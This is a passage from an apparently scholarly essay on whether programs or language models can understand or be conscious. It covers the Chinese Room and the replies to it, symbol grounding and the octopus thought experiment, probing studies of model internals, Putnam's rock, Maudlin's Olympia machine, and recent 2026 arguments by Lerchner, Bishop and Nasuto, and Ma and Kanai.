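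But it does not exclude all of them. If a program's symbols fit the restaurants of one town perfectly, down to the menus, they would fit those of an exact duplicate of that town equally well. Something other than the pattern of the symbols must make them about this town's hamburgers, and Searle seems to be right on this narrower point.

### Running the recipe

Chalmers accepts that programs are purely syntactic, but he objects that strong AI makes a claim about *running* programs, which are physical systems with causes and effects inside them. A recipe is a set of marks on paper that aren't crumbly, yet a cook can follow it to make a crumbly cake. A compiler or an interpreter, which is software that translates a program's text into operations of the machine, has the cook's role. So axiom 1 is true of programs but doesn't apply to the running system, which is what is supposed to have a mind.

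According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Margaret Boden had argued in 1988 that a program has "a toehold in semantics" because of what it causes a machine to do. A formula on a blackboard has no effect until a person acts on it, whereas a running machine that reaches the instruction to print a letter makes the printer print it. Daniel Dennett similarly remarked that a program lying on a shelf can't cause anything, not even an addition.

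Searle knew that every program runs on some hardware and that the hardware has causal powers. He said his own computers gave off heat and made a humming noise. But strong AI holds that the hardware's physical features are irrelevant. He concluded that its supporters must mean either syntax in the abstract, which has no causal powers, or the physics of a particular machine, which they have declared irrelevant.

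The parity machines built from relays, from gears and from a hat have very different physics but share one pattern of causes. Strong AI is a claim about such patterns, which are neither abstract formulas nor limited to one material. Searle's derivation is therefore invalid as a proof about running programs unless he adds the premise that these patterns cannot produce meaning.

Chalmers's parody supports him less than it first appears to. A recipe specifies its ingredients, and a cook who follows every step with sand instead of flour will not get a cake. Searle thought that minds, too, depend on what they are made of. Chalmers has shown that Searle's derivation doesn't prove this, but he hasn't shown that the right steps would be enough in any material. Boden's toehold in meaning is also small. An instruction to print has its effects inside the machine or at the printer, whereas a symbol for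 a hamburger has to refer to something further away.

### A computer with a camera and arms

The robot reply, which Searle heard at Yale, is an attempt to connect a computer's symbols to the things they stand for. Its supporters would put the computer inside a robot with a television camera for seeing and with arms and legs for walking about, hammering nails, eating and drinking. Such a robot could learn what a hamburger is as a child does, by seeing, handling and perhaps tasting one.

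Searle objected that people who make this reply tacitly concede his main point, that manipulating symbols is not enough, when they add causal relations with the outside world. He also denied that the addition helps. He imagined the man back in the room, with the room now inside the robot. Some of the symbols that reach the man come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors. If a hamburger is on a table in front of the robot, the man receives a string of digits, looks it up in his book, and sends back another string that closes the robot's fingers around the bun. He has more symbols to handle than before, but he still does not know that he is looking at anything or picking anything up.

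In his 1980 reply, *Searle on what only brains can do*, Jerry Fodor accepted the first objection and rejected the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a computer with the right causal connections to the world could have beliefs about it, but that connections running through a man in the robot's head are not the right ones. The failure of one kind of link does not show that every kind would fail. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right connections were.

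Fodor's answer is logically sound, but it isn't obvious why the man should break the causal connection. If a clerk looked into a fuel tank every minute and set the needle of a gauge to match, the needle would still show how much fuel was left. Fodor needed an account of causal links that explained how a man following instructions breaks them, but he didn't have one.

Searle replied to Fodor with a dilemma. In his example, egg foo yung, a Chinese-American omelette, causes the symbol for egg foo yung to appear in the room, by any route Fodor likes. If the man is unaware of this causal connection, the symbol is still a squiggle to him. If the connection somehow teaches him what the symbol means, he understands because of what he has learned, and the explanation of meaning no longer relies on symbols and causes alone.

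The dilemma depends on assuming that a symbol means something only if someone is aware of its meaning, and that this someone would be the man. Dennett accuses Searle of confusing a claim about getting semantics from syntax with one about getting *consciousness* of semantics from syntax. The man is also an odd person to ask, because his answers would differ from the robot's. If we ask the robot in Chinese what it sees, it might answer that it sees an old friend. If we telephone the man and ask him in English, he will describe the walls of his room. And if the robot destroyed part of a city, nobody would charge the man with the crime. Like Cole's arguments about the virtual mind, these examples show whose thoughts they would be if there were any, but not whether there are any.

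Some of Searle's critics at Berkeley and Stanford offered a combination reply, which describes a robot with a brain-shaped computer in its skull. The computer's program reproduces all the synapses of a human brain, and the robot behaves exactly as a person would. Searle said that only the robot's appearance and behaviour would persuade us that it had thoughts, and that the copied synapses added nothing. He argued that if we found a man inside, matching meaningless symbols by rule, we would regard the robot as an ingenious dummy. By contrast, he said, we ascribe thoughts to dogs and apes because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because they are made of the same sort of stuff as we are, with recognisable eyes, noses and skin.

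Searle thinks that once we can explain the robot's behaviour by its program, we have no more reason to attribute thoughts to it. The same argument would apply to people. Neuroscientists hope one day to explain everything a person does by the firing of neurons, without mentioning thoughts, and nobody would conclude that people have no minds. We have good reason to be confident that dogs think because they are made of similar stuff to us, but that doesn't justify denying that robots could think because they are made of something else. Searle himself allowed that something with a different chemistry might think.

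### How a state could be about kiwis

Fodor spent much of the next two decades looking for the right causal connections. Brook and Stainton's *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* describes the general view that mental content is nothing more than causal or lawlike relations between brain states and the world. These relations can hold without anyone being aware of them. A photograph is of Turing because of how light from his face reached the film, even if the person looking at it takes him for somebody else.

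In its simplest form the theory runs as follows:

State S of a system is about kiwis if and only if kiwis cause S.

The system might be a brain, a robot or an arrangement of water pipes. The theory has difficulty explaining error. Suppose that kiwis put the robot into state S, but in dim light a hedgehog does too. Then both kiwis and hedgehogs in dim light cause S, so the theory implies that S is about kiwis-or-hedgehogs-in-dim-light. On this view, the robot has made no mistake about the hedgehog, because S is true of it. No state could misrepresent anything, which is absurd, since beliefs can be false.

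Fodor proposed that the hedgehog connection depends on the kiwi connection, but not the reverse. Hedgehogs cause S only because they look like kiwis, so if kiwis stopped causing S, hedgehogs would stop too. But a robot with better eyes could learn to ignore hedgehogs and still respond to kiwis. S is therefore about kiwis. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan appealed to history instead. On their approach, S is about kiwis because natural selection or learning kept it in use for its connection with kiwis, and a response to a hedgehog is a malfunction, like a heart skipping a beat.

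Dretske concluded that if lightning struck a swamp and by chance assembled a molecule-for-molecule copy of you, the copy would have no beliefs, because none of its states would have the right history. Most machines would lack real beliefs for the same reason, a conclusion that most supporters of strong AI would dislike. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his account apparently makes room for artificial systems that acquire the right history by learning.

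Searle accepted none of these theories, and philosophers have found counterexamples to all of them. He thought the inner workings of the brain are enough to determine the content of a thought. On his view, he could have exactly the same visual experience of a tree if there were no tree, provided his brain was in the right state. As a brain in a vat, he could have all his present beliefs, though most would be false. Hilary Putnam argued the opposite in 1981. He claimed that a brain that had always lived in a vat, connected to a computer that generated a virtual world, could not wonder whether it was a brain in a vat. It would never have had any contact with brains or vats, so its words could not refer to them.

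If Putnam is right, a computer in a sealed vault and a computer in a robot could run the same program while only the robot had thoughts about hamburgers. Strong AI in its original form would be false, at least for thoughts of that kind. A weaker thesis would survive:

∃P ∃R ∀x [(x runs P and x stands in relation R to its surroundings) → x has a mind].

Searle could fairly say that this is not the thesis he set out to refute, but it concedes very little to his own view of the mind. Relation R consists of causes and perhaps a history, and it involves no neurons. What a mind is made of would therefore still not matter, and brains would need R as much as computers do. The philosopher Georges Rey holds that functionalists had wanted something like this from the start. On his version, a mind must be able to perceive, reason and make decisions as well as converse, and its states get their meaning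 from its computational organisation together with its causal relations to the world.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

A supporter of strong AI who dislikes this retreat can look for meaning inside the machine. On internalist theories, states form a kind of mental dictionary, in which a state gets its content from its connections with other states. A state might represent kiwis because it is linked to states for "bird" and "flightless", and the state for "flightless" gets its content from its links to states for negation and flying.

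In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Stevan Harnad (1990) imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each string of symbols she looks up leads only to more symbols, never to anything she understands. If she already had a language, she might still manage it. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts by looking for patterns, but they relied on their knowledge of other languages and of the sorts of things people write about. In Harnad's harder version, she has no such knowledge, because she must learn Chinese as her *first* language from the same dictionary. He thought that a purely symbolic computer is in that position, and he used the term "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how its symbols could ever mean anything to the machine itself.

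Harnad proposed grounding a small stock of elementary symbols in the senses. A system would first form analogue copies of what its sensors pick up. It would then learn to extract the features that distinguish members of a category from everything else, which he thought neural networks were well suited to do. The names of these categories would be its elementary symbols, and it could combine them to form new ones. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, will probably recognise the first zebra she sees.

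Harnad's dictionary example is a strong argument against theories that derive all meaning from links between symbols. However, not every word needs to be grounded directly, since most of us have never seen a zebra outside a zoo or a picture, and nobody alive has experienced the year 1066. The important questions are how much grounding a system needs and whether it must come through the system's own senses. Harnad came to think that even a robot with well-grounded symbols would lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding.

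### The octopus on the telegraph line

Language models learn mostly from text, which makes them seem like Harnad's student with an enormous dictionary. They turn text into lists of numbers, called vectors, and work on those instead of following hand-written rules for symbols. Churchland and Churchland thought that networks of this type escape Searle's argument, because symbol manipulation is at most a skill a network might learn, not its basic way of working. Searle replied that a serial computer can compute anything a parallel network can. Either way, the problem of meaning remains, because it is no more obvious how a list of numbers could be about hamburgers than how a squiggle could.

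Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the problem its best-known modern form in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at spotting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will respond to almost any message. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

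At first A notices nothing, because small talk follows familiar patterns. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus can still pass for B by offering vague praise, though it could not build the catapult itself. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and urgently asks how to use them for defence. The octopus does not know what bears or sticks are, and it cannot work out what to say from the earlier messages. Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, which usually concerns something outside language. They concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning.

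Bender and Koller tried the question about the bear on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and its replies were useless. Later models give A sensible advice. The story predicted poorly what training on text could achieve, partly because the octopus had heard only two people chatting, while language models have been trained on a large share of what has been written about bears. Many models now learn from images as well, and their developers train them further on whether their answers are good. But Bender and Koller's argument about meaning did not depend on the prediction, because it allows that an octopus might give excellent advice about bears and still have no idea what a bear is.

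In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière tried to identify what the octopus lacks. They point out that people use "grounding" for at least five things, including links to the senses, links between words, and a shared understanding between speakers. They argue that only referential grounding bears on whether a model's states are about anything. A state has referential grounding if it is connected to things in the world in the way that causal and historical theories of content describe. Cameras are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A model can learn to match pictures with captions and still only be relating one set of data to another.

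Text carries a lot of information about the world because people wrote it in response to the world. A model's internal states could therefore be causally connected to bears through the people who met them. On a theory like Millikan's, the states must also have the function of tracking bears. Mollo and Millière describe two ways they could acquire it. After its initial training, a model is usually trained further using people's ratings, which reward accurate answers, so states that track the facts persist because they track them. In some narrow domains, learning to predict text may also be enough to favour states that represent what the text is about.

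Their second route depends on what researchers find inside the models. The first has a weakness, because raters reward answers they like, and those are not always true. A state that survived because it pleased raters would have a different function from one that survived because it tracked bears. Still, the proposal makes the question partly empirical, and it requires the learning history that Dretske thought most machines lacked.

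### Boards and maps inside the models

*Emergent World Representations* (2023), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, tested whether a language model forms an internal model of a board game. The researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from 20 million made-up games of Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. After training, it proposed an illegal move about once in 10,000 predictions. The researchers then trained a simpler network, called a probe, to read from the model's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares. When they trained the same kind of probe on an untrained language model, it was wrong about 26%.

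A probe might find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity to represent a particular disc as white instead of black. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that could not arise in a real game and so could not have appeared in its training data.

Othello has 64 squares and simple rules. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) that they could read a place's location from the activity of Llama-2, a larger, text-only model from Meta, as it processed the place's name. Using tens of thousands of places around the world, they fitted a simple linear formula that accounted for about 91% of the variation in latitude and longitude among places held back for testing.

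In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues, who had traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, published further cases from the same model. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, the model used largely the same internal features for smallness and for opposites. These activated a feature for largeness, and other features selected the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", the model gave a synonym in each language. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The researchers also asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When they replaced those features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento".

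Other experiments have found models that predict well without a coherent picture of what they are predicting. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a model on directions for taxi journeys in New York. It almost always chose a possible next turn, but the street map they reconstructed from its choices included streets that do not exist, some passing over others. When they closed 1% of the streets, forcing the model to find detours, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and another team trained a model on the orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits accurately, but when the researchers adapted it to predict forces, the law that best described its answers differed from Newton's and changed with the sample of planetary systems.

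So models sometimes contain structure that corresponds to the world and affects what they do, and sometimes rely on shortcuts. Researchers have to check which is true for each model and each subject. Where the structure exists, it refutes the idea that a language model can only string together words that often occur together. It also weakens the comparison with a student lost in a dictionary, because a student who worked out a map of China from the dictionary alone would have learned something about China.

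### Whose meaning, and who understands

A printed street map also has structure that corresponds to a city. Searle would call its meaning *derived*, because it depends on people who read the map, whereas a person's thoughts have *original* intentionality, which doesn't depend on a reader. Finding a map inside a machine does not settle whether its meaning is derived or original. But unlike a printed map, which does nothing until someone consults it, the Othello model's internal board affects its next move whether or not a researcher looks. For Dretske or Millikan, this goes a long way towards original meaning, and a suitable history would supply the rest. Dennett thinks all intentionality is derived, including ours, so there is no original meaning for the model to reach.

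Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, defends machine understanding while leaving phenomenal consciousness aside. Masley relies on Block's notion of access consciousness, the availability of information to many parts of a system at once. Masley argues that human thinking and understanding mostly do not depend on consciousness, and that current models can reproduce the access that the remaining cases require. Masley blames the opposite view on a picture of the mind as a theatre in which an inner observer watches every thought. As a comparison, Masley notes that nobody now objects to saying that a forklift lifts a crate, although only people and animals once lifted things. Masley also suspects that serious people in 1960, if shown a current model, would say that it could think and understood its words.

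This defence has strengths. People who deny that models understand often predict that the models will fail at anything new, and such predictions can be tested. Understanding also comes in degrees. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued in 2023 that chatbots understand some of what they say roughly the way people understand quantum mechanics, whose equations we can use without knowing why they are as they are.

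A critic can accept every experiment on internal structure and still disagree. The forklift example supports less than Masley needs, because lifting is moving something upwards, but people dispute whether understanding is also a matter of what a system can do. People in 1960 had not yet heard of Block's lookup table or the Chinese Room, and their first reaction would be evidence of how they used the word "understand". Roger Schank, whose story programs prompted Searle's argument, had changed his mind by 2015 and said that no computer understands what you tell it.

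Models' reports about their own understanding do not help either side. In 2024, ChatGPT first answered that it understood English words, then that Searle's argument applies to systems like itself and that it lacks genuine comprehension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the contradiction as a sign that such systems still have some way to go. But developers train models in how to describe themselves, and Claude's mistaken account of carrying the 1 shows how far such descriptions can be from how a model computes its answer. Reports from a model that always claimed to understand would therefore be no better as evidence.

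The most persistent disagreement is over whether understanding has to be conscious. Terry Horgan wrote in 2013 that the real lesson of the Chinese Room is that original intentionality requires inner states with a felt character. If he is right, finding a map or shared concept inside a language model could not show that it understands anything. Researchers find such structures by measuring what information the model's states carry and what those states cause, and the measurements would be the same whether or not the states felt like anything. Those who tie meaning to causes and history reply that this makes meaning depend on something no one can detect from outside, even in other people. They can explain how a state comes to be about hamburgers without mentioning experience, but Horgan and Searle would say that this is not enough to make the state a thought.

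## A rock, a water machine and what it takes to run a program

Arguments about what a program can produce assume that some things run a given program and others don't. Hilary Putnam, who had done as much as anyone to establish functionalism, came to doubt this. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he set out a proof that every ordinary open system realises every abstract finite automaton. A finite automaton is anything with a machine table and a finite number of states, like the parity machine. An open system, such as a rock, is one that outside influences like light and gravity can reach.

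### Seven states of a rock

Take a table with two states, in which A always leads to B and B always leads to A. Over seven steps it goes through ABABABA. (The parity machine does this if someone feeds it six 1s in a row.) Putnam claimed that any rock does it too, say between 12:00 and 12:07. His proof has three steps:

1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Its surroundings keep changing, and gravity and electromagnetic radiation carry the changes to it, so its condition tracks the passing of time.
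2. Call the range of physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute state 1, the range for the second minute state 2, and so on up to state 7. By step 1, no two of these overlap.
3. Define A as "state 1, 3, 5 or 7" and B as "state 2, 4 or 6".

The rock is now in A for the first minute, B for the second and A again for the third, as the table requires. Putnam argued that A also causes B, in the sense of "cause" used in physics. Someone who knew the laws of nature, the rock's exact state during a minute in A, and everything reaching its surface could calculate that it would be in B a minute later. The same method works for any table. If A is defined as "state 1, 4 or 7", B as "state 2 or 5" and C as "state 3 or 6", the rock goes through ABCABCA in the same seven minutes.

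Functionalists can't easily object that "state 1, 3, 5 or 7" isn't a proper state, because they think pain can be one physical state in a human and a very different one in an octopus. On their view, pain is also a list of different physical states that have only a role in common.

The theorem covers tables without inputs and outputs. For systems that have them, Putnam drew the weaker conclusion that anything with the right inputs and outputs realises every table consistent with those inputs and outputs. Block's lookup table would then realise whatever program Aunt Bertha's brain runs, and functionalists could no longer point to an inner difference between the two. Putnam concluded that functionalism, if correct, would imply behaviourism.

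Searle reached a similar view with a shorter argument. In a lecture published in 1990, he said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall had the same structure as the program. A big enough wall, he said, would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. He gave no proof, and he allowed that a stricter definition of computation that took causes into account might exclude the wall. His deeper point was that something is a symbol, much as something is a chair, only because people use it or regard it as one, whereas mass and molecules would exist even if nobody had ever lived. Searle had used the Chinese Room to argue that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax, and he now added that syntax is not intrinsic to physics.

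If everything runs every program, running the same program can't explain why two systems have the same kind of mind. Strong AI holds that for some program P, whatever runs P has a mind. The rock runs P, so it has that mind. You have it too, along with every other mind a program can produce, because you run all the programs. Your program couldn't explain why you are thinking about lunch while your neighbour is thinking about her taxes, since she runs it too. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) restate an argument of this kind that Bishop first published in 2002 under the name "Dancing with Pixies". They argue that if computation is enough for consciousness, then rocks, clouds, rivers and the economy are conscious. Someone could accept that conclusion, but the theory still wouldn't explain what makes a person conscious, because it applies equally to a rock.

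### What the rock would have done

Putnam's proof relies on a record of what happened. If someone had given the parity machine a 0 instead of a 1 at the fourth step, it would have stayed in the same state, and an electrician could demonstrate this with the relays. But Putnam's A and B are lists of states that the rock did pass through. If a passer-by had kicked the rock at 12:03, it might well have entered states on neither list.

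Chalmers based his reply on this point in two papers, from 1994 and 1996. He argued that a system runs a program only if, for every state in the table and every input, it would go into the next state the table gives if it were in that state and received that input. This must hold even for combinations of state and input that never occur in the actual run.

He then found that this isn't enough. Suppose the rock contains a reliable clock, which goes through states 1 to 7 whatever happens around it, and a dial, which is any feature that stays where someone sets it. When the dial is at position 1, odd clock states count as A and even ones as B. At position 2, the labels are swapped. With the dial at position 1, the rock goes through ABABABA, and it would have gone through BABABAB if it had started in B. With more positions on the dial, this method works for any table without inputs. A similar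 method, using a record of past inputs, works for any table with inputs as long as the system gives the right outputs.

The trick depends on treating each state as a single item without parts. Chalmers therefore required a state to be a combination of many elements, like the contents of a computer's memory cells. A separate part of the physical system must realise each element, and each part's next value must depend on the present values of the others in the way the program specifies. A thousand parts with two values each have 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible combinations of values, and these relations must hold for all of them. Regions of a rock are extremely unlikely to affect one another in that way.

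Rocks still run some programs under this definition. Chalmers accepted that everything implements some computation, such as one with a single state that leads to itself. He also accepted that one system can run several programs at once. Neither consequence harms strong AI, as long as the programs rocks run are too simple to give rise to minds.

Some indeterminacy remains, though less than before. Bishop and Nasuto give the example of a gate that outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. The gate computes AND if 5 volts means TRUE, but it computes OR if 0 volts means TRUE, because its output is 0 volts whenever at least one input is. Chalmers can accept this, since the pattern of causes is the same under both readings and only the names differ. Bishop and Nasuto also note that the number of consistent readings falls as a system gets more complex.

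A gate that Shagrir described in 2001 is harder to dismiss:

| Inputs | Output |
|---|---|
| Both above 5 volts | Above 5 volts |
| Both below 2.5 volts | Below 2.5 volts |
| Anything else | Between 2.5 and 5 volts |

This gate computes AND if only voltages above 5 volts count as high, and OR if all voltages above 2.5 volts do. Inputs of 3 volts and 7 volts are different under the first grouping but the same under the second, so swapping names cannot turn one description into the other. Chalmers's conditionals are true under both groupings.

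### What a mechanism is for

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini would settle such cases by asking what the mechanism is for. He set out his mechanistic account most fully in *Physical Computation* (2015). On this account, a system computes only if it is a mechanism whose function is to turn some states into others by a rule that depends on differences between the states and not on what they are made of. The states don't have to represent anything.

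On Piccinini's account, a rock computes nothing because it has no function. A stomach's function is to break down food, which depends on chemistry, so a computationalist who adopts the account can answer Searle's complaint that a stomach would count as running programs too. The account also settles what Shagrir's gate computes. If the components that receive the gate's output respond only to voltages above 5 volts, it computes AND, and if they respond to anything above 2.5 volts, it computes OR.

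The drawback is that what a part computes now depends on its surroundings, and ultimately on what the whole system is for. An animal's organs have functions because they contribute to goals such as survival, while a computer's components have functions because they serve the goals of its users. Bishop and Nasuto describe a chess program that first controls the pieces in a game and then a row of coloured lamps in an art installation. If having a mind depended on functions of this kind, whether a computer had one could depend on how people used it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to combine Piccinini's theory with strong AI, but not for the theory itself, which is about computing rather than consciousness.

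### Olympia

Chalmers's repair relies heavily on what a machine would have done but never did. Tim Maudlin had already argued in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), using the example of a machine made of water troughs, that a computationalist theory of experience cannot rely on this.

Suppose that a certain program produces an experience, such as a minute of toothache, when a Turing machine runs it on a certain tape. The tape is divided into squares that hold symbols, and a moving head reads a square, changes it or leaves it alone, and goes to a neighbouring square according to a table. The construction then goes as follows:

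1. Build an ordinary Turing machine, called Klara, out of plumbing. Its tape is a row of troughs, with a full trough for 1 and an empty one for 0. A moving arm checks each trough it visits, fills or drains it if the table requires, and moves on.
2. Run Klara once on the chosen tape, and write down which trough the arm visits at each step and what it does there.
3. Build a second machine, Olympia, with its troughs arranged in the order of the visits. If Klara's arm went to troughs 4, 5, 4 and 3, Olympia has four troughs in a line, with a pipe joining the first and third so that their water levels match.
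4. Let Olympia's arm travel along the line once. At each trough it does what Klara's arm did at that step, without checking anything.
5. For each step, add a spare copy of Klara, with a linkage to a float in the trough. If the water level ever differs from the record, the float stops Olympia's arm and starts the spare, which continues as the program requires.

After step 4, Olympia goes through the same changes of water level as Klara but doesn't run the program. If a trough had been full when it should have been empty, Klara might have done something different, while Olympia's arm would have carried on as before. The spares correct this, so after step 5 all the conditionals are true. But on the recorded run the water levels are always as expected, so the spares never move. If someone cut every linkage, Olympia's arm would still move in exactly the same way over the same water.

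Maudlin's key premise is that whether a system has an experience during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period. Olympia's activity is the same with the linkages intact or cut, so it has toothache in both cases or in neither. If it has toothache in both, an arm passing once along a line of troughs is enough for toothache, even when no suitable program is running. This is formally compatible with strong AI, but the program no longer explains the toothache. If it has toothache in neither, Olympia with intact linkages runs the program without having toothache. This refutes strong AI about experience, since one could build an Olympia for any program.

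In 2002 Bishop applied the reasoning about the water machine to a robot whose program contains instructions that it never reaches on a particular run. A programmer could delete these one at a time without changing anything the robot does on that run. Only a fixed list of steps would remain, and it is hard to see which deletion could have ended the robot's experience.

A computationalist can reject Maudlin's premise and hold that unused capacities matter. They do matter to some properties, since lifeboats make a ship safer even if nobody uses them. But a ship's safety depends on what would happen in an accident, while a toothache seems to be happening now. It would be strange if cutting a linkage that wasn't moving could stop the pain.

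Other philosophers accept that the spares are irrelevant. Eric Barnes argued in 1991 that the causal history of the activity matters as well as the activity itself. The two machines differ on the actual run because the water level in a trough helps to determine what the arm does next in Klara but not in Olympia. Colin Klein proposed in 2008 that running a program consists in the working parts exercising their own dispositions. A system can then run a program on some inputs without having the extra structure it would need to run it on others. On both views, the spares cannot turn Olympia's fixed sweep into a run of the program. These replies are better, but they revise Chalmers's condition by requiring the conditionals to be true because of parts that are at work. We then need a further theory to identify those parts.

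### The mapmaker

None of these repairs answers Searle's claim that symbols exist only for an observer. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) develops that claim into an argument that running a program could not make any computer conscious. Lerchner is a researcher at Google DeepMind, writing in a personal capacity.

A transistor settles at 5 volts for purely physical reasons. Lerchner calls this settling discretisation. Counting that state as a 1 is a separate step, which he calls alphabetisation. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but both voltages may count as the same symbol in the computation. He argues that physics doesn't provide a finite set of symbols, so an agent, which he calls the mapmaker, has to impose one. The mapmaker forms concepts by finding what many of its experiences have in common, then assigns physical tokens to those concepts.

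Lerchner thinks that physics gives rise to consciousness, that conscious beings then form concepts, and that computation comes last. Functionalists think instead that physics gives rise to computation, and computation to consciousness. If Lerchner is right, computation cannot explain how conscious beings came to exist, because it requires a conscious being.

Lerchner argues against Piccinini using a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. The series represents a melody with one key, and the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices with other keys. With a different set of symbols, it is noise. Lerchner concludes that a mechanism has no computational identity until a mapmaker supplies the key.

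Lerchner agrees that sensors, as in the robot reply to Searle, can connect a robot's symbols to things in the world, but he denies that this could give the robot experiences. He argues that the robot's program still operates only on symbols that a mapmaker has already defined. For example, a sensor turns heat into a voltage, and a converter that people have calibrated turns the voltage into a number. The program turns this number into other numbers, which the motors turn into movement. Lerchner uses the term "transduction fallacy" for the belief that manipulating these symbols could produce a subject of experience.

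He adds that a symbol's meaning has no effect on the chip, which would switch the same way if the symbol meant nothing. He argues that if the robot had experiences, the chip's material alone would have to be responsible for them, regardless of the program or the body attached to it.

Lerchner also answers several likely objections:

- Consciousness might emerge from complex computation as wetness emerges from water molecules. He replies that wetness depends on what the molecules physically do, whereas a description doesn't become the thing it describes by growing more complex.
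- Neural networks work with continuous quantities instead of symbols. He replies that chips store these quantities as floating-point numbers, which come from a finite set. Even an analogue chip needs someone to decide which of its physical states count as a result.
- Algorithms can sort data into categories without human labels. He replies that a cluster of data points isn't a concept of red unless an experience of red lies behind it.
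- A mapmaker inside the head would need another mapmaker inside *its* head. He replies that the mapmaker is the whole living organism, and no inner reader is required.

Lerchner is right if a computation includes what its symbols mean to somebody, but functionalists use the word for a pattern of causes. If a circuit responds in the same way to 2.0 and 2.1 volts, it would go on doing so without the engineers who chose its threshold. The melody and the share prices are different interpretations of one causal pattern, as the counter and the lamp were of the parity table. Only the interpretation as noise, which groups the voltages differently, raises the harder problem of Shagrir's gate.

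The argument about the chip's material has a gap too. Loading a different program changes the charges in the memory and the order in which transistors switch. A functionalist can therefore hold that some patterns of activity in a chip produce experience and others do not, just as the same brain supports experience when awake but not in dreamless sleep. Lerchner points out that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts. A neuron also fires because a voltage crosses a threshold. He believes that in a living creature the pain is part of the physical process, but functionalists can likewise claim that pain is part of the right pattern of causes.

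Lerchner says his argument needs no complete theory of consciousness. But it does rely on the assumptions that concepts require experience and that experience depends on a system's physical constitution rather than its causal pattern. Anyone who accepts both has already rejected strong AI as a view about experience.

### Whether mechanisms need a mapmaker

Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner's conclusion and extend it to mechanistic accounts. They regard these accounts as an advance because they connect computational descriptions to the physical organisation of the brain. One account they discuss is David Kaplan and Carl Craver's rule that a good computational model must correspond to the parts and activities of the mechanism. Bishop and Nasuto answer that this improves the description but doesn't turn it into the thing it describes.

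In their main argument, a computation that a brain and a chip both carry out cannot be identical to either of them, so it must be an abstract type that they share. Mechanistic accounts narrow the type, but Bishop and Nasuto think that somebody still has to decide which systems belong to it. They also reject the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski's suggestion that evolution settles what a brain mechanism computes. They argue that natural selection favours a mechanism for what it does for the animal, and that several computational descriptions can fit the same useful mechanism.

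The argument about types proves too much. Biologists had to work out what a bacterium and a whale have in common as living things, but both were alive before anyone did so. Bishop and Nasuto's own theory also relies on a type. They hold that consciousness requires a system whose metabolism produces and maintains its own parts, and many different systems fit that description. They say that they identify only each *instance* of consciousness with a particular physical process. But to tell whether an unfamiliar machine contains a relevant process, we have to know what makes a process relevant, and that means describing a type. Their point about evolution is stronger, because Shagrir's gate shows that there can be more than one way to group a mechanism's states.

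Bishop and Nasuto also discuss the cognitive scientist Ron Chrisley's objection that computation could be an essential part of what makes some systems conscious without being sufficient. Similarly, a McLaren may be essential to winning a Grand Prix even though the team also needs a good driver and a pit crew. Bishop and Nasuto reply that the physical processes alone produce any consciousness, but this relies on their disputed claim that "computation" is just a description of some of those processes. Even if Chrisley is right, strong AI is false, because it requires the program to be sufficient.

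### Organisation without an interpreter

Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma have developed a functionalist answer to the mapmaker argument. Bishop and Nasuto quote Kanai's slogan for it: "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), Ma and Kanai distinguish three ways of fixing what a system computes: an interpreter can choose labels, such as TRUE for 5 volts; a scientific theory can guide which physical states to group together; or the system's own dynamics can determine the right level of detail. Ma and Kanai accept that consciousness cannot depend on an interpreter's labels, so they require that the relevant organisation stay the same when someone relabels the states. But they deny that all computational organisation is therefore relative to an observer.

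Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, give a more exact definition. The groups of physical states must make a difference to how the system behaves, and the present group, the input and any outside intervention must together determine the next group. Two systems have the same organisation if their states, inputs, interventions and measurable parts can be paired so that corresponding changes always have corresponding results. In simplified form, the condition on states is

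h(next(s, a)) = next′(h(s), h(a)),

where s is a state of the first system, a is an input or intervention, and h gives the counterpart of each in the second system. Moving one step and then finding the counterpart must give the same result as finding the counterparts first and then moving one step.

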